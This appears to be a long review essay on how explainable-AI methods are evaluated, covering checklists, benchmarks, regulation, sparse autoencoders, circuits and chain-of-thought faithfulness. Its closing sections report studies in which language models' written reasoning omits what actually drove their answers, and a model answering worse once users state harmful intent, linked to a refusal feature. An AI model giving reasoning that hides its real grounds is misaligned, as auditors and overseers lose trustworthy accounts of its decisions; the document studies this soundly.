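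Counterfactual explanations are one of the proposals' good examples because they have a precise definition. The properties an explanation needs depend on its purpose. Telling a refused applicant that she would have got the loan if she were ten years younger may be perfectly faithful to the model, but she cannot act on it. An evaluation could check whether applicants who receive counterfactual explanations do better next time. The bank also has to decide what each person may change. For example, a loan officer might be allowed to overrule a decision but not to retrain the model.

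The paper ends with a checklist for papers on explainability:

- Does the paper define its goal precisely, for a particular use and audience?
- Could an experiment refute its main claim?
- Does it test faithfulness in a way that fits the goal?
- Does it describe a concrete real-world use, rather than a vague benefit such as "helps trust"?
- Does it test the method in that setting, with people?

Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that perhaps no single paper will meet all five criteria. Where a study with people is impossible, they would accept an automated test validated for the specific task. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for essentially the same thing nine years earlier, which suggests that the practice had not become routine. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want reviewers to value a well-defined problem or a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right, so that researchers have less reason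 to add another method.

Moshkovitz and colleagues answer three objections. One is that existing methods are too flawed to build foundations on, so researchers should discard them and explore new ones. They reply that foundations can be goals and evaluations for future methods, as well as theorems about existing ones. This is convincing, because researchers need some way of judging methods to know which to discard.

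Another objection is that new methods can help practitioners now, while foundations may take years. Proponents reply that good principles may bring larger and more lasting advances and avoid wasted effort on dead ends. This prediction may well be true, but they do not estimate how much near-term benefit would be lost. The loss might be modest, since they do not ask for a pause in developing methods.

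One objection is that deep learning researchers also found their methods before they had a theory. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that those researchers could clearly see their progress, because predictions improved on shared benchmarks. XAI has no such signal of progress, so more methods would probably add to the confusion. The tests of faithfulness contradict one another, which supports them on this point.

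However, their answer is a stronger argument for better evaluations than for definitions. Image-recognition researchers made rapid progress without a theory of vision because they could all measure error rates on the same photographs. If that is the right lesson, XAI could start with a few shared tasks and refine its definitions later, which is closer to Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix. Moshkovitz and colleagues do not want a single universal benchmark because the details vary by domain, but several teams could still share a benchmark for one task, such as reviewing loan refusals.

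### Models that need no separate explanation

The reforms so far mostly try to improve explanations. Rudin and colleagues would rather avoid the need for post-hoc ones by training readable models. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys constraints, chosen for its field, that make it easier for people to understand. Training then minimises

average prediction error + C × interpretability penalty,

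where C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for a more readable model.

Suppose the penalty is the number of rules. A list of 20 rules makes errors on 18% of applications, and a list of five rules makes errors on 20%. With C = 0.002, the totals are 0.22 and 0.21, so the procedure chooses the shorter list. Halving C to 0.001 changes the totals to 0.200 and 0.205, so the procedure chooses the longer list.

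Rudin and colleagues doubt that there is a single best definition of interpretability, but they do not see this as a problem, because developers can choose an interpretability penalty to suit the problem at hand, as they already do with measures of accuracy. This approach needs much less agreement than a general standard for explanations would.

They also deny that readable models must be less accurate. Many different models often predict about equally well, and the more of them there are, the more likely one of them is readable. Reading a model also helps developers find errors in their data, which can improve accuracy.

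Their main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use to predict reoffending. It can require more than 130 inputs, so typing errors can affect people's sentences. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a model in which race was important, and Rudin and colleagues say the journalists wrongly concluded that COMPAS itself used race in the same way. Yet COMPAS seems no more accurate than a small decision tree with a couple of variables, which a court could understand without an approximation.

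A readable model solves the problem of faithfulness, but the apartment experiments showed that it can still fail to help people. It therefore needs the kind of user studies that Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. Many modern models also have no known readable version.

### Verification instead of explanation

Afroogh and colleagues want people to stop relying on post-hoc explanations to justify decisions to users, and they doubt that reform would help. One of their arguments concerns a simpler model, M₂, used to explain a black box, M₁. If M₂ represents M₁ faithfully and completely, then M₁ was never a black box and needed no explanation. If it does not, someone needs a third model to explain how M₂ relates to M₁, then a fourth, and so on.

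I don't think this argument works. A complete and faithful M₂ would be a success, because it would turn a model nobody understood into one that people could read. An incomplete M₂ does not need another model to explain it, since researchers can measure how often its predictions match those of M₁. Some explanations don't involve a second model. For example, the bank can run its own model once to check the claim that an applicant would have been approved on £45,000.

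Their practical argument is stronger. They cite a study of 457 clinicians in which biased AI advice with explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help the clinicians recognise the bias. This shows that the explanations offered too little protection, though not that they caused the harm.

Their main alternative is verification. Experts would test a system's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes, certify its performance under controlled conditions and keep audit trails. Other people would then rely on the certified system, much as patients take paracetamol even though scientists do not fully understand how it works.

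They also propose three other lines of research:

- working out when an AI system's output counts as scientific knowledge
- adapting AI systems to different groups of users, with experts as intermediaries
- studying models' internals to help developers, without claiming to explain the world

The last of these keeps LIME and SHAP as tools for developers, so Afroogh and colleagues would mostly change what people use these methods for rather than abolish them.

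Verification works best when people know what to measure, such as recoveries and side effects in a drug trial. A bank cannot test for a form of discrimination it hasn't thought of, and this kind of incompleteness is why explanations seemed necessary. A certificate also doesn't tell an applicant why the bank refused her. Afroogh and colleagues concede that expert verification could create bottlenecks, introduce the experts' biases and give powerful interests too much control.

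### Where the proposals conflict

The proposals disagree about where to start. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted to derive working definitions from data about how well methods help people, while Moshkovitz and colleagues think an evaluation has little meaning until someone has defined its goal. Haufe and colleagues go further and want formal definitions before anyone designs a method. Starting with data seems reasonable for a task with a measurable outcome, such as catching a model's mistakes. But a notice of "principal reasons" needs a definition first, because no experiment can show which reasons count as principal under the law.

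The proposals also disagree about who needs to understand the model. Moshkovitz and colleagues want to test explanations with the people who will use them, such as applicants or loan officers. Afroogh and colleagues think most users do not need to understand the model as long as qualified experts have verified its outputs. If applicants could not follow an explanation, Moshkovitz and colleagues would therefore count it as a failure, while Afroogh and colleagues would consider the problem largely irrelevant.

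Researchers also disagree about whether explanations should increase trust. Afroogh and colleagues, following DARPA, treat users' trust as the main purpose of XAI and criticize explanations for often failing to build it. Rudin and colleagues say that an interpretable model should let people decide whether to trust it, and that they may decide not to. An explanation that leads a loan officer to distrust a bad model has served its purpose, but it would count as a failure in a study that measured only whether her trust increased.

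Some researchers have contributed both to proposals for improving explanations and to proposals for doing without them. Haufe, who leads the call for formal definitions, also co-wrote the paper by Afroogh and colleagues. Rudin, who wants readable models wherever possible, co-wrote the checklist for improving explanations. These positions are compatible if each applies to a different situation. A bank with tabular data could train a readable model, while a hospital with an opaque image model could verify the model's outputs and test any explanations on its own doctors.

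## How far has evaluation practice changed since 2017?

The proposals called for researchers to state what an explanation is for and to test whether it is faithful and whether it helps people. Several reviews have since counted how many papers do so. Automatic tests have become more common, but there is no sign that studies with people have.

### What the counts show

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few example explanations that looked sensible. About 58% used a quantitative test, and 22% ran a user study. Only 23% of the user studies involved domain experts, so about 5% of all papers evaluated explanations at the most demanding of Doshi-Velez and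 Kim's three levels.

Evaluation practice has improved somewhat. Nauta and colleagues cite a review by Nunes and Jannach in which only 21% of 190 studies from 1990 to 2017 had any evaluation beyond toy examples. In Nauta and colleagues' own sample, the share of papers with a quantitative test rose slightly over the years, and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell. The share with a user study stayed at around 20%.

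In 73 papers, about 40% of those with a quantitative test, researchers measured only one quality, often "coherence", the review's term for plausibility. A paper could therefore count as quantitatively evaluated because its heatmaps matched the regions people had marked, even if nobody had checked whether the model used those regions.

The best source for later years is the position paper by Moshkovitz and colleagues, which analyses 617 explainability papers from three machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They date the papers to 2023 and 2024, though the last of the six meetings was ICLR 2025. They used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed to do. They then repeated the analysis on papers from CVPR and ACL, leading conferences on computer vision and language processing.

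| What the paper claims to contain | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | CVPR 2025 | ACL 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new method, as its main contribution | 77% | 77% | 66% |
| A comparison with existing methods | 74% | 65% | 64% |
| Experiments on faithfulness | 56% | 62% | 55% |
| A new test | 17% | 12% | 20% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% | 0% | 4% |
| A user study | 11% | 19% | 20% |

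At the machine-learning conferences, more papers proposed a new test than tried out explanations on people. If 17% of the 617 papers proposed at least one test, the field gained more than 100 tests from these six conferences alone.

The labels are not very certain. The team checked 25 of the language model's answers by hand and agreed with 22 of them, or 88%. With so few answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The check also covered barely more than one answer per question, so it is almost no help in judging the accuracy of any single row in the table.

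The user-study figure is unlikely to be a large overcount, though. If the language model had wrongly answered "yes" for 12% of the papers without a user study, it would have reported at least 12%, even if no paper had one, rather than the 11% it did report. It could still have missed some studies. The model recorded only what papers claimed, so the 56% includes any paper that presented a test as a test of faithfulness, whatever the test's baseline or settings.

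### Did user studies become rarer?

The share of papers with a user study was 22% in Nauta and colleagues' review and 11% in the later one. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, while the later sample also includes analyses of existing methods. This difference in sampling cannot explain the whole gap. Even if every user study in the later sample came from the 77% of papers that proposed a method, the rate among those papers would be only about 14%.

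The choice of conferences probably matters more. The earlier review included meetings on vision, language, the web and data mining, and its 22% is close to the later figures for CVPR and ACL. But those later figures come from very few papers. The percentages in the last two columns all fit counts out of 26 and 56 papers, so the 19% at CVPR would be five user studies. The evidence therefore doesn't show a decline, but it also doesn't support the idea that the 2017 proposals led to more studies with people.

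We cannot compare the two reviews on faithfulness, because Nauta and colleagues divide it differently. Their "correctness" tests include removing the top-ranked features one by one and recording how the output changes. Removing all of those features at once and checking whether the decision changes falls under "output-completeness". Most other researchers would count both as tests of faithfulness.

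Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a librarian, they found 18,254 papers in the Scopus database that mentioned XAI or a similar phrase in the title or abstract. Searching those titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human feedback" left 253 papers. Three people scored each of these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested explanations with people.

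This figure is a minimum, because Suh and colleagues read none of the other 18,001 papers and their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for this kind of experiment. They argue that even if they had missed nine out of ten papers with such experiments, the true figure would still be only 7%. But reviewers who read whole papers found user studies in 22% of a different sample, so the search may have missed more than nine in ten. Some of the 18,254 papers also do not need a user study. Suh and colleagues accept this for papers that use explanations to make scientific discoveries, but think these are a small minority.

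Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part. Some relied on two or three experts, and many recruited students, even though developers often intend explainable AI tools for people like doctors or pilots. Many studies asked participants only whether an explanation was "explainable", or had them compare it with an obviously bad one, such as one with grammatical errors. The experiments with photographs of meals showed that people may prefer the explanations that help them less, so these studies provide little evidence of usefulness. The 11% and 22% in the other reviews probably include some such studies too.

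In *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, Sokol and Vogt (2024) attribute contradictory findings to the rapid spread of user studies without clear guidelines. Researchers either copy questionable procedures from earlier papers or invent their own. More user studies alone would therefore not make results comparable.

Cost is the obvious reason to avoid user studies, but Nauta and colleagues also collect several arguments against relying on them. People tend to favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises methods that reflect the model more closely. Early user tests can also lead researchers to abandon a promising idea. And a small change of settings can generate thousands of different explanations, too many to show to participants. These are good reasons to test faithfulness automatically, but a paper that claims to help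 users should still include a user study.

### Shared tests and shared software

Sokol and Vogt point out that automatic tests of explanations date back to at least 1995, when researchers were measuring the fidelity, consistency and comprehensibility of rule-based explanations. But the field lacked agreement on which tests to use and how to run them. Since 2017, researchers have tried to create that agreement through benchmarks, software, catalogues and reporting forms.

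The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung, Jain and colleagues released in 2020, came closest to standardising particular tests. It combined seven text datasets in which people had marked the words that justify each answer. It scored plausibility and faithfulness separately, the first by how well explanations matched those words and the second by sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and gave researchers the same data and formulas for both. Two of its creators, Jain and Wallace, had started the dispute over attention a year earlier.

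Other researchers did adopt its tests of faithfulness. Saifullah and colleagues used sufficiency on scanned documents, and Shanklin and colleagues analysed both tests for credit decisions. But the details of a test change with the setting. An experimenter can delete a word from a text, but must replace an applicant's income with some other number. Comprehensiveness scores in two papers may therefore come from rather different tests.

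Quantus, a software library by Hedström and colleagues, standardised the code for evaluating explanations. *Unifying VXAI* reports that it includes 27 tests, covering faithfulness, robustness and complexity. Researchers who use such a library no longer have to write each test from scratch, which removes one source of accidental differences. They still have to choose the tests, the baseline and the number of removals, so two users of the same library can get opposite rankings.

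OpenXAI, which Agarwal, Krishna and colleagues released in 2022, standardized more of these choices by supplying datasets and trained models as well as tests. It also introduced public leaderboards that rank explanation methods, following the arrangement that worked for image recognition. But a leaderboard for explanations has to rank methods by tests that may conflict, and OpenXAI covers mainly tabular data. Later comparisons of methods on photographs and documents, such as LATEC and DocXEval, assembled their own data and sets of tests.

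No single software library became the standard for evaluating explanations, as could have happened if one had been convenient enough for everyone to use. By 2023, one review had collected 86 tests from 17 rival toolkits, according to *Unifying VXAI*. Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, list the gaps in several toolkits. For instance, the M4 benchmark measures faithfulness but not robustness, and Ferret handles only text.

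Seth and Sankarapu also complain that Quantus has trouble aligning explanations with human judgement. That would be a fault in a test of plausibility, but Jacovi and Goldberg asked for tests of faithfulness that don't depend on human judgement. Seth and Sankarapu would presumably disagree, because they want reliable tests to rest on human judgement and real-world use. Researchers who differ on this point will not accept the same software as a standard.

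### Catalogues and definitions

*Unifying VXAI* found 362 publications that introduce or use tests that evaluate explanations without human participants, and sorted the tests into 41 groups by how they work. It also classified them by the type of explanation they suit and by seven criteria: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency.

This helps researchers find a test and notice when a supposedly new one already exists, but it doesn't help them decide which of the 41 kinds to trust. It hasn't settled the vocabulary either. Nauta and colleagues had earlier proposed twelve criteria, which at least one later review adopted, and only two of those names, continuity and consistency, also appear on the list in *Unifying VXAI*. *Unifying VXAI* tabulates 30 earlier reviews, many with their own criteria.

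In spring 2025, researchers met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science seminars, to develop reusable experiments for evaluating explanations. *Explainability in Focus*, by Stumpf, Teso and Daly, reports on the results. One participant, Timo Speith, presented preliminary findings from a review of 160 publications, which had proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating XAI systems, many of which overlap or differ only in name. Another participant, Nava Tintarev, noted that XAI researchers have rarely tried to replicate one another's studies.

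The seminar's main contribution was a set of working definitions. They include a distinction that could change practice, between perceived understanding, which researchers measure with questionnaires, and actual understanding, which they measure by testing what people know about the system. For example, a loan officer might say she understands the bank's model but be unable to predict which applicants it will refuse. An explanation that raised only her perceived understanding would make her overconfident. The report recommends measuring both kinds of understanding, and checking an explanation's fidelity and stability before showing it to anyone.

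Even at this meeting, participants used basic terms differently. The report defines fidelity as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's decision-making process, and avoids the word "faithfulness" because it might suggest belief or trust. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. He called such an explanation "faithful" if the model accepts the facts and steps in it, so an explanation could meet his definition without meeting the report's definition of fidelity.

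The seminar therefore did not standardise a test, and it has not yet standardised a criterion. Researchers can adopt or reject its specific definitions, but adopting them would mean replacing terms that hundreds of papers already use.

### A form to fill in

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) makes a more modest proposal, that every paper introducing a test include a short form describing it. The form covers which criterion the test measures, what it assumes, when it fails, how it relates to other tests, and what to do if their results conflict. It also covers "gaming risk", meaning how a method could get a good score without giving better explanations.

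These questions address real failures. Gipiškis and Kurasova reviewed 11 earlier surveys of evaluation and found that papers often introduce a test without saying which criterion it measures, and rarely interpret disagreements between tests. If a card for pixel flipping had included Stassin and colleagues' findings about scattered pixels, someone comparing Grad-CAM with a gradient method would have known to be careful.

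The form standardises only reporting. It does not require any particular test or any study with people. Gipiškis and Kurasova call it a minimal standard that leaves deeper disagreements unresolved. Researchers can fill it in without first agreeing on what faithfulness means, which should make it easier to adopt.

It leaves out whether a high or a low score is good. The example card describes the deletion test, in which a good explanation produces a small area under the curve. One warning on the card is that a method could get a "high" score by making the model's confidence collapse, but a collapse would produce a small area. Another is that correlated features can make the score "artificially low" when the model falls back on a feature that is still visible, but this would keep the model's confidence up and the area large. The card seems to use "high" to mean "good", so a reader who took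 it literally could rank explanation methods in reverse order. A field for the score's formula and direction would fix this.

Gipiškis and Kurasova report no use of the cards by others, which is unsurprising for a 2026 proposal. They suggest that workshops try the cards first and larger conferences then add them to the checklists authors already complete. They expect a requirement from reviewers to work best. If the cards became widely used, readers could at least see why two papers reached different conclusions, even where neither was wrong.

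### Has anyone built the matrix?

None of these projects provides Doshi-Velez and Kim's table of how well people do each task with each explanation method. ERASER, Quantus and OpenXAI do not measure how people perform with an explanation, and *Unifying VXAI* excludes tests with people by design. LATEC's results form a similar table, but its tests are all automatic.

Colin and colleagues' heatmap experiments come closer. They measured the usefulness of six methods on three tasks, which fills 18 cells, though with lay participants instead of experts. Their results also suggest that the empty cells would be hard to predict. Across the six methods, the correlation between usefulness on the husky and leaf tasks is only about 0.2, and with so few methods, even that could be chance. Matrix factorisation requires that results on some tasks predict results on others, and researchers would need many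 more tasks to find out whether they do.

Pooled analyses could fill some cells from existing studies, but Haag's analysis compared only broad types of explanation. To compare individual methods, researchers would need several studies that used the same task and measured performance in the same way. Such studies are hard to find because few have been replicated.

In 2026, Moshkovitz and colleagues still list the lack of a shared benchmark as an open problem, asking what the "Imagenet" for XAI would be. Sokol and Vogt think a single formula for evaluation is unlikely. They would instead test the parts of an explanation system separately and collect the tested parts in a library. The inventor of a new way to compute counterfactual explanations, for example, would have to show that its outputs were correct and suited to the field, but would not need a new user study, because researchers have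 already tested counterfactuals with people.

This would save a lot of money, but it conflicts with another of their arguments, that results with users tend not to hold outside the experiment's setting. If that is true, a success with counterfactuals in one setting is weak evidence that they will help a loan officer in another. The library would need to record the task and users for each result, and would then closely resemble Doshi-Velez and Kim's table.

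### What laws and standards require

Researchers might have converged faster if a law or technical standard had specified which test an explanation must pass. None of the main laws or standards does, although several set criteria, some of them quite specific.

In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) amended Regulation B, which contains the American rule on principal reasons, but the changes listed in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* don't alter what a bank has to tell an applicant. The main change removes liability for practices that disproportionately harm a protected group without any intent to discriminate, which affects what an auditor might look for in a bank's model.

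The CFPB's official commentary sets no number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help. An appendix to the regulation, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, adds that creditors need not say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may say "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". So the bank has to name a few top factors, but not their size or direction. It therefore avoids some of the disagreements between explanation methods, such as those over the sign of an effect, but still faces the most important one, over which factors come first.

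Colorado has taken a different approach. From January 2027, banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). They must also show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or account, and let them correct mistakes. An applicant whose credit use was recorded wrongly could then find the error even if her notice did not name that factor. This requires no test of faithfulness, because a list of the inputs doesn't show which ones mattered.

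In Europe, the Court of Justice gave the most detailed guidance in February 2025, in a case involving the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the GDPR gives people in her position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues had argued that the GDPR created no such binding right.

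The Court also ruled that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible. A bank could not meet this duty by sending an applicant the exact contributions of 400 variables. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not name a test, but the bank or a court's expert can check such a statement by running the model again.

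Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither article includes a method for measuring whether an explanation is clear, meaningful or accurate.

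Technical standards have not filled this gap. In 2021 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published four principles for explainable AI. A system should give reasons for its outputs, its users should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system works, and the system should operate only within the limits of its knowledge. The second and third principles separate understandability from faithfulness, which many research papers fail to do. But the document is voluntary guidance and sets no test for either. ISO/IEC TS 6254, an international technical specification from 2025, describes approaches to explainability and gives guidance on which suit which objectives, but it does not set a score that an explanation must reach.

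Seth and Sankarapu argue that companies will struggle to show that they comply with the AI Act until standard tests exist, and they want researchers, companies and regulators to develop benchmarks for each sector. Such benchmarks make sense for a narrow claim that someone can check directly, such as a counterfactual. For lists of important features, a compulsory test could make things worse. Suppose a regulator required banks to use the deletion test and replace deleted values with zero. A bank could then try several explanation methods, pick the one that scored best under that baseline, and call its notices faithful, even if the average applicant would have been a better comparison. Seth and Sankarapu recognise this danger and ask for tests that resist manipulation, but existing tests of faithfulness depend too heavily on their settings to do so.

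## Do newer methods for language models have agreed tests?

Much recent research on large language models uses neither LIME nor SHAP. Some researchers study a model's internal activity, an approach called *mechanistic interpretability*. Others read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Both approaches became popular years after Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for better evaluation, so they are a second case for comparing lock-in with fragmentation.

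### What sparse autoencoders do

A language model splits text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Each layer represents a token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A single number often responds to several unrelated things. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, this happens because the model has more concepts than numbers, so it stores each concept as a direction (a pattern across many numbers), and the directions overlap.

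A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to untangle these patterns. As Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, define it, an encoder turns the activations x into a much longer list z, and a decoder uses z to rebuild them as x̂:

z = σ(xW_enc + b_enc), x̂ = zW_dec + b_dec.

The function σ sets weak responses to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₀, where ‖z‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries in z, so the SAE has to rebuild the activations from only a few entries. Each entry is a *feature*, and researchers hope each one matches a single concept, such as baseball. Another language model usually labels each feature after reading passages that activate it.

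Researchers can also use features to *steer* a model. To make it write about baseball, for example, they fix the baseball feature at a chosen strength α. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure adds back whatever the SAE did not reconstruct, so the edited activations are x + (α − z_f)w_f, where x is the original activations, z_f is the feature's original value and w_f is its direction. Steering with an SAE therefore adds a multiple of one direction, as many simpler methods also do.

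At first, researchers judged SAEs mainly by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. Bushnaq (2024) pointed out in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that when the SAE's version replaced one layer's activations, the model usually predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computing power. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality", though he guessed that SAEs could be useful.

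### AxBench and a reply

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gave steering methods a common test. They used two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model, with two layers from each and 500 concepts per layer. For each concept, the steered model answered ten ordinary instructions. Five of these served to choose the steering strength and the other five to score it. A language model rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean,

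3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency).

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, but a fluent answer that ignores the concept gets 0.

Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning, which adjusts the model through further training. SAEs also did worse than *difference-in-means*, which takes the average activations on texts that contain the concept, subtracts the average on texts that do not, and adds a multiple of the result. Since SAEs steer by adding a direction too, this suggests that their directions were worse than those found by subtraction.

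AxBench also tests whether a method can detect a concept in a text. Some texts are deliberately difficult because they use a related word in a different sense. For example, if the concept is baseball, a text about animals might contain the word "bat". SAEs again did worse than difference-in-means.

The comparison was somewhat uneven. For each concept, methods that learn from labelled examples could use up to 144 of them, while an SAE relied on the automatic label of one feature. If the label was wrong, the SAE failed even if it had a good feature for the concept. On the other hand, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from lists of SAE labels, so each one supposedly had a feature.

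Jørgensen and Hansen tested whether better labels would help. They matched features to the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate steering strength for each feature. SAEs then came close to the benchmark's figure for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, but still did worse than prompting.

This result supports SAEs less than it seems to. Jørgensen and Hansen discarded features that had little influence on the model's output and kept the 50 best remaining matches. Their test shows how well an SAE's best features steer, while AxBench tests whether a method can steer towards a concept that someone else has chosen. A safety team that needs to control a particular behaviour cannot substitute a concept that the SAE happens to represent well.

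### Testing claims about circuits

In *circuit analysis*, researchers make the more specific claim that certain components of a network and the connections between them carry out a particular task. For example, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, studied why Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku gives wrong answers to people who say they intend harm. The model answered all 129 of their two-choice questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when they added a statement of harmful intent to each question.

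They traced the errors to an interaction between features that detect harm and a feature associated with refusal, which made the model pay less attention to the correct option. Suppressing the refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. This is good evidence that the feature contributes to the errors, a claim that an experiment could have refuted. The result does not show that they found every part of the circuit or that another method would have found the same one.

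*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares such methods on four tasks and five models. One of its two tracks tests methods for finding circuits. Methods are scored by the area under a curve of faithfulness across circuits of different sizes, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition built on the benchmark. A good method finds a small circuit that preserves the model's behaviour.

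The other track tests whether a method can find an intermediate variable in the model's computation. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and a researcher claims to have found where it stores the carried 1. If the claim is right, changing the stored value to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32. The best method on this track, distributed alignment search, learns from labelled examples. SAE features were no better than the model's own neurons, which need no extra training.

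The competition also shows that shared tests can help methods improve. Entrants could see one another's results on a public leaderboard, and they improved on both tracks. For instance, combining several methods helped to find circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects. Moshkovitz and colleagues were still looking for this kind of cumulative progress in XAI as a whole.

But researchers can agree on a score without agreeing on what a circuit is. The circuit track measures what is left after removing most of a network, so someone still has to decide what replaces the removed parts, just as someone has to decide what replaces the deleted pixels in a deletion test. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) at first treated the definition of a circuit as a detail to fill in later, but came to think it was the main problem.

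### Readable features in an untrained network

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applies the logic of the randomisation checks for saliency maps to SAEs. Researchers train an SAE on a network with random weights, then score how interpretable the SAE's features are. The features get similar scores to those from a trained network, even though the random network has learned nothing.

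The scores are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found concepts the model learned, but they do not prove that features from trained and random networks are the same. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that the readable features from random networks tend to respond to simple things, such as one particular token. Even a random network represents different words differently, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "bank" in it. A feature for financial risk would be much more surprising. The researchers also found little similarity between SAE features from a small trained model and those from a randomised copy.

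SAEs also give different results for the same model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared. They concluded that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up a model's activity rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses. If so, researchers cannot score an SAE by how many true features it recovers, because they have no complete list to compare it with.

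### Do the new tests agree?

*SAEBench* (2025) combines several tests instead of choosing one. Besides reconstruction, it tests whether automatic labels fit the features, whether a few features are enough to detect a concept, and whether removing features also removes a model's knowledge of a subject or its reliance on a spurious correlation. It also checks for *feature absorption*, in which a specific feature replaces a general one in some cases. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because a separate snake feature activates instead.

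A suite like this lets researchers compare SAEs on the same tests, but they still have to decide which test matters. Another benchmark, *CE-Bench* (2025), followed six months later and measures only the interpretability of SAEs.

The tests that compare SAEs with other methods agree better than tests of feature attribution usually do.

| Test | Result for SAEs |
|---|---|
| Steering a model (AxBench) | Worse than prompting, fine-tuning and difference-in-means |
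| Steering with selected features (Jørgensen and Hansen) | Close to LoRA, worse than prompting |
| Detecting a concept (AxBench) | Worse than difference-in-means |
| Finding intermediate variables (MIB) | No better than neurons |
| Automatic interpretability scores | Similar for trained and random networks |

On tasks with a stated goal, a simpler or supervised method usually did best. AxBench and MIB are not fully independent evidence for this, since Geiger co-wrote both. Wu and colleagues also mention a study in which SAEs did as well as any rival at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (patterns for searching text) in code. Still, these results are a better guide to choosing a method than the conflicting tests of heatmaps, largely because it is easy to check whether a model steered to write about baseball does so.

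### When a model explains itself

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before giving an answer. This text can be a justification for an answer the model had already reached, even though it looks like a record of how the model reached it. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers suggested a wrong answer in the prompt or reordered the options. This changed the models' answers without a corresponding change in their stated reasoning.

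Other early tests change the model's written reasoning. Researchers ask the model to answer without reasoning, or they insert a mistake into the reasoning, paraphrase it or replace it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same despite a mistake or the loss of the text, it may not have depended on the written reasoning.

These tests can disagree because they check different claims. Suppose a bank asks two language models to review a loan application, and the file includes a note saying that a colleague favours refusal. Both models refuse the loan because of the note.

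| How the model works | Same answer without reasoning? | Answer changes if someone alters the reasoning? | Reasoning mentions the note? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides at once, then reports its real reasons | Yes | No | Yes |
| Follows its written steps, but the note made it choose harsher ones | No | Yes | No |

The model that decides at once fails the tests of whether it used its written reasoning, even though that reasoning is true. The model that follows its steps passes those tests, but what it writes omits the reason it refused the applicant. The last column should matter most to an auditor looking for improper influence, and the middle column to an engineer who wants to correct the model by editing its reasoning.

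Real tests also give conflicting results. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Parcalabescu and Frank in which measures of faithfulness gave different results on the same data. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) compares tests that edit the reasoning text with tests that make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training a model to do better on one test does not reliably improve its results on others. The thesis concludes that these tests measure different aspects of faithfulness and that researchers should report their results together.

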